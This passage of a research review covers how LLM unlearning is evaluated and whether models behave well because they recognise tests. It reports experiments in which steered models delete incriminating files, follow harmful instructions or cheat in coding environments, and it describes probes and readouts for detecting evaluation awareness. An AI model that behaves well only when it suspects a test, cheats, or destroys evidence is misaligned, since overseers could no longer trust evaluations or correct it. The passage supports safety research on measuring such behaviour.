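Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that relearning tests can teach a model knowledge it had really lost. They used TOFU, a popular set of questions about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a model that could not have known about these authors because it was released before the set existed. After training on 100 to 500 of the questions, Phi-1.5 did significantly better on questions it had not seen. The invented authors apparently share patterns, which a model can learn from some authors and apply to others. A researcher who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered knowledge.

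The remedy is to run the same retraining on a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this with their random birthdays, and the model scored at most 31.2%, not far above guessing. Researchers usually have no such model for facts learned in pretraining, so they have to choose facts that seem independent of each other. Learning the dates of some events seems unlikely to raise a model's accuracy on unrelated events almost to its original level, but smaller recoveries are more ambiguous.

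Prompts can also carry information. Some tests search for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to specify the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions. The calculation shows only that a string could hold these answers. Researchers had optimised the string used in the test on fewer than ten questions, so it probably didn't contain the other answers. In a more direct test, Feng and colleagues optimised a string on a model that had memorised the answers, then gave it to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

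How much knowledge a model seems to recover also depends on how researchers score its answers. After retraining, the unlearned models that Feng and colleagues tested chose the correct letter about as often as the original model did. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the written answers, some models recovered much less. A model might have relearned how to take a multiple-choice test without regaining full access to what it knew.

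*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) raises the more basic objection that fine-tuning produces a new model instead of examining the unlearned one. This is a good reason not to use relearning to find out what a model uses now. It matters less for irreplaceability, which is about whether further training could restore the behaviour.

More recent studies compare unlearned models with models retrained without the data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained both kinds on the forgotten material and found that models treated with common unlearning methods recovered it rapidly. Its own method slowed the recovery but did not match a retrained model. Since both kinds of model get the same additional training, a difference in how quickly they learn the material is better evidence of leftover knowledge than recovery alone.

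The form of the retraining text can matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten answers came back after training on sentences of the same form about other people or things, but not after training on text about the same topic in a different form. This suggests that unlearning had partly taught the models to avoid a type of sentence. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) also found that training on unrelated concepts brought an erased one back, in a network small enough for researchers to read the concepts directly from its weights. The weights moved almost exactly in the direction that reversed the erasure.

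Newer unlearning methods still don't prevent models from recovering knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) compared several methods after adjusting them to give the same initial accuracy. All the models recovered after brief retraining, and the study's own method only slowed recovery. But in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retrained models stayed below their original performance, and the gap was wider when researchers had made them forget 30 to 50% of the material. Some of the knowledge may have been lost, or the retraining may have been too short.

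Researchers can't yet predict recovery well from a model's internal activity. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites work that measured how accessible forgotten facts were inside models. This measure predicted which models would recover more, but it didn't reliably predict which facts would return. A probe might therefore help compare unlearning methods but be of little use for checking whether one person's data is gone.

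### Concepts that return in other neurons

Retraining can also restore a concept after researchers permanently delete the neurons that represented it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez fine-tuned small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all the neurons by how differently each responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

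In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the F1 score, which combines how many names the model finds with how many of its findings are right, changed as follows:

| Stage | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 |
| After pruning | 0.034 |
| After two more rounds of training | 0.915 |
| After eight more rounds | 0.928 |

The concept had moved. Before pruning, neurons that responded strongly to place names were most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. The neurons that began responding to place names tended to have responded to something similar before. For example, one that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" after retraining. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were already primed for the concept, but they say the relationship is too loose for a firm conclusion.

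The pruned neurons were clearly replaceable. It is less certain that they were necessary for place names in particular, because the scores for place names and for all names both fell by about 95%, as one would expect from general damage. In DistilGPT2, pruning the half of the neurons most associated with place names lowered the overall score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

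The quick recovery doesn't show that the concept survived somewhere in the pruned network, because the model could have learned it again from the retraining data, which was full of labelled place names. The model had needed only three rounds of training to learn the task originally, so it is less surprising that it recovered most of it in two. To find out whether anything left over had helped, researchers could prune the same number of neurons from a model that had never learned the task and see whether it learns more slowly.

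## Has ablation shown whether models behave well because they think they are being tested?

Developers have used a form of ablation to test whether their own models behave well because they think they are being tested. Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented situations where it could deceive someone, sabotage a project or destroy evidence, and count how often it does. If the model behaves well only because it recognises these situations as tests, a low count is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use.

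### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It is verbalised if the model writes that the situation looks like a test, and unverbalised if the recognition shows only in its internal activity.

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it measured. Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests on a related model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The company explained, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model often wrote that it was in a test, so the results might not reflect its behaviour in similar real situations. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, evaluation awareness was also the main concern that METR, another outside evaluator, had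 about the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Filtering the training data may not prevent evaluation awareness. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes removing every example that showed evaluation awareness from an early stage of a small training run. Awareness still rose over the rest of the run.

### Weakening the representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

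A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an attempt to weaken evaluation awareness inside the model and see whether its behaviour got worse. The researchers chose 14 vectors that they suspected of representing or supporting it:

- four SAE features that had become more active on alignment tests during training, including "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety";
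- six more SAE features, mostly concerned with fiction, imagination or simulation;
- four differences between the model's activations on paired prompts, such as one that describes a scenario as fictional and one that describes it as real.

They then steered against these vectors instead of deleting them, subtracting a fixed amount at every token regardless of how much of the vector was present. For example, subtracting 5 units from an activation that contained 2 would leave −3. For the vector that separates fictional from real scenarios, this would push the model towards treating the scenario as real. That suits the practical question, since a deployed model should normally treat its situation as real, but it doesn't show what the model would do with no information about whether the scenario is real.

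Anthropic ran the experiment on three sets of tests. The honeypots are scenarios in which the model can protect its own position by doing something unethical, such as deleting files. Misaligned actions are the harmful or dishonest actions that each test is designed to detect.

| Test | Unmodified model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, vectors weakened | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
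|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, weakening any of the vectors made the model mention a test less often. Weakening most of them led to misaligned actions on 0% to 5% of prompts. A rate of 1% is a single prompt, so the smallest effects are weak evidence by themselves. The largest are harder to dismiss, because weakening ten random SAE features, with vectors of the same length, produced no misaligned actions in up to 1,000 runs. Weakening the random features also reduced mentions of a test, but by less.

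These controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. But they control for size only in the SAE feature edits, because the researchers did not bring the four prompt-based vectors to a common length. A random feature may also have little to do with anything in the scenario. Features for something the scenarios do contain, such as office emails, would have been a more demanding control.

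Anthropic repeated the experiment on a version of the model from earlier in training. Weakening almost any of the vectors completely stopped that version from mentioning tests. Its misaligned actions also increased more than the final model's, in some cases beyond Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour partly through evaluation awareness and partly in ways that don't depend on it.

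The researchers also weakened the vectors during 50 longer audits, in which another model plays out a scenario over several turns. Weakening several of the vectors increased the behaviour that the auditing model flagged as concerning, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

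Other researchers have tried similar interventions on models whose weights are public. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* used linear probes to find activity related to test awareness, then steered models towards or away from it. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, reports that this significantly affected safety behaviour and that the effect differed between models. The result for one Claude model therefore can't be assumed to hold for other models.

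### What the change in behaviour could mean

Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it thinks it is being tested. That is probably right for the honeypots, but other factors could explain at least some of the effect.

The vectors may represent more than their names suggest, as the "short" feature in Gemma-2-2B did. For example, weakening the "fake or suspicious content" feature might make a model less likely to notice that an instruction is improper, whether or not it suspects a test. One transcript counts against this explanation: with that feature weakened, the model wrote that using a set of private data would violate the stated policy, then used the data anyway. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the vectors also encode ethical behaviour, because neither the paired prompts nor the text that activates the features refers to good or bad conduct, but it can't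 rule this out.

Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the modified model deleted incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should, which is unusual for misaligned responses to these scenarios. Anthropic suggests the model may have taken every available action without considering the ethics, or the edit may have degraded its reasoning. The researchers excluded garbled transcripts, but this wouldn't detect milder damage. Testing the model on difficult but harmless tasks with the same vectors weakened would be a better check.

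It is also possible that writing "this looks like a test" keeps the model from misbehaving, and that weakening the vectors increases misbehaviour by preventing the remark. The file-deletion example is evidence against this, because the unmodified model didn't mention a test when it refused to delete the files. This suggests that unverbalised awareness matters, but it is only one example.

An edit can also change behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. To check this, Anthropic took ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier version, with nothing weakened. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features from the first group predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance. These features may therefore affect normal behaviour, but they explain little of the variation, and a correlation can't show that they cause it.

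If evaluation awareness does improve the model's behaviour, the model might be hiding bad intentions, or, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Reading internal states

Auditors can also try to read evaluation awareness from a model's activations without changing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of a language model. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens.

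They used the method on Claude Opus 4.6, sampling 50 tokens from each response and counting the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure of evaluation awareness moved as expected. Rewriting prompts to make them more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised it on all six evaluations in that experiment, and steering away lowered it. The steering check is weaker than it looks, because the researchers steered at every layer, including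 the one they read, so the descriptions might partly have reflected the vector they had just added or subtracted.

The percentages are useful for comparisons but not as absolute rates. If a description mistakenly referred to a test just 0.1% of the time, independently at each token, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss cases. In a blackmail scenario, it found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the sampled tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

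Like a probe, this kind of readout can't show that the model uses the information, but researchers can turn it into an intervention. In one small experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt that described a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had a smaller effect. This is better evidence that the model was using the reward information than the description alone is.

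### What the 43% figure means

Anthropic's later system cards also discuss evaluation awareness, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting internal representations of it. According to hugobowne's notes, *Evaluation Awareness*, internal readings indicated that this model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In the Claude Mythos 5 card, published the same month, Anthropic described rates of awareness as significant and said the model did not always verbalise it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

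For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a pipeline of AI models examined internal readings for each audit transcript and scored the role of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

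The LessWrong user cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and argues that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The scoring scale, as cheema quotes it, supports this criticism for the 43% figure. A transcript can score 6 if awareness made the model more honest, more cautious or less cooperative, or if the model would have made the same choice anyway.

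The score is a judgement that the model used its awareness of being tested. It doesn't show whether the model needed that awareness, so we can't conclude that 43% of the good behaviour would disappear outside a test. We also can't compare the 43% with the 8–9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a rate of misaligned actions after an intervention, or with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which includes cases where the model considered that it might be in a test but showed no sign that this affected its choices.

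### Changing the prompt

A much simpler experiment measured the direction and size of an effect by adding one line to a prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a programming environment that tempts them to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is probably relevant to both.

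The drop of 27 points is large, but it comes from one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line also tells the model that someone is measuring its behaviour, which might discourage cheating even outside a test. Comparing it with a line about routine monitoring of real work would help separate the effect of being monitored from the effect of suspecting a test. The experiment also strengthens the model's suspicion that it is being tested instead of removing it. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the original runs, its cheating rate without any suspicion could be higher than 34%.

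### When weakening the belief changes nothing

Weakening the vectors produced no misaligned actions on the financial-crimes tests. Anthropic takes this as a positive sign that the model's good behaviour doesn't come only from evaluation awareness. This is reasonable, but the model might still have recognised the tests in some other way.

A model could represent a scenario as fictional, as a simulation and as a test of its conduct. If any one of these were enough to make it behave well, weakening just one would not change its behaviour. The honeypot results are weak evidence of something similar, since every vector affected how often the model mentioned a test but only some affected its actions. Anthropic suggests that some of the vectors may relate to talking about tests and others to recognising them.

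Weakening the vectors together would be a better test. Fourteen vectors make only 91 pairs, so researchers could test them all, with a random pair of the same size as a control for each. They could also train a new probe on the edited activations to see whether it can still distinguish tests from real use. If it can, the activations still contain some information from the cues in the prompt, and a null result would be only weak evidence of what the model would do without them.

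Rare misbehaviour can also go unseen if there are too few prompts. If weakening a vector made the model misbehave on 3% of honeypots, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 prompts. With 50 prompts, the chance would be about the same for a rate of 6%. Either rate would matter in a model that will handle millions of conversations.

A null result would be more convincing if the same procedure had worked on a model known to behave differently in tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes deliberately training such models. Researchers know how these models behave when they don't detect a test, so they can see whether weakening their evaluation awareness brings that behaviour out. If the procedure failed on them, it could not provide much reassurance about Claude. Even if it succeeded, it might miss awareness that had developed during ordinary training, because a model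 could represent that awareness in more ways than a habit researchers had taught it.
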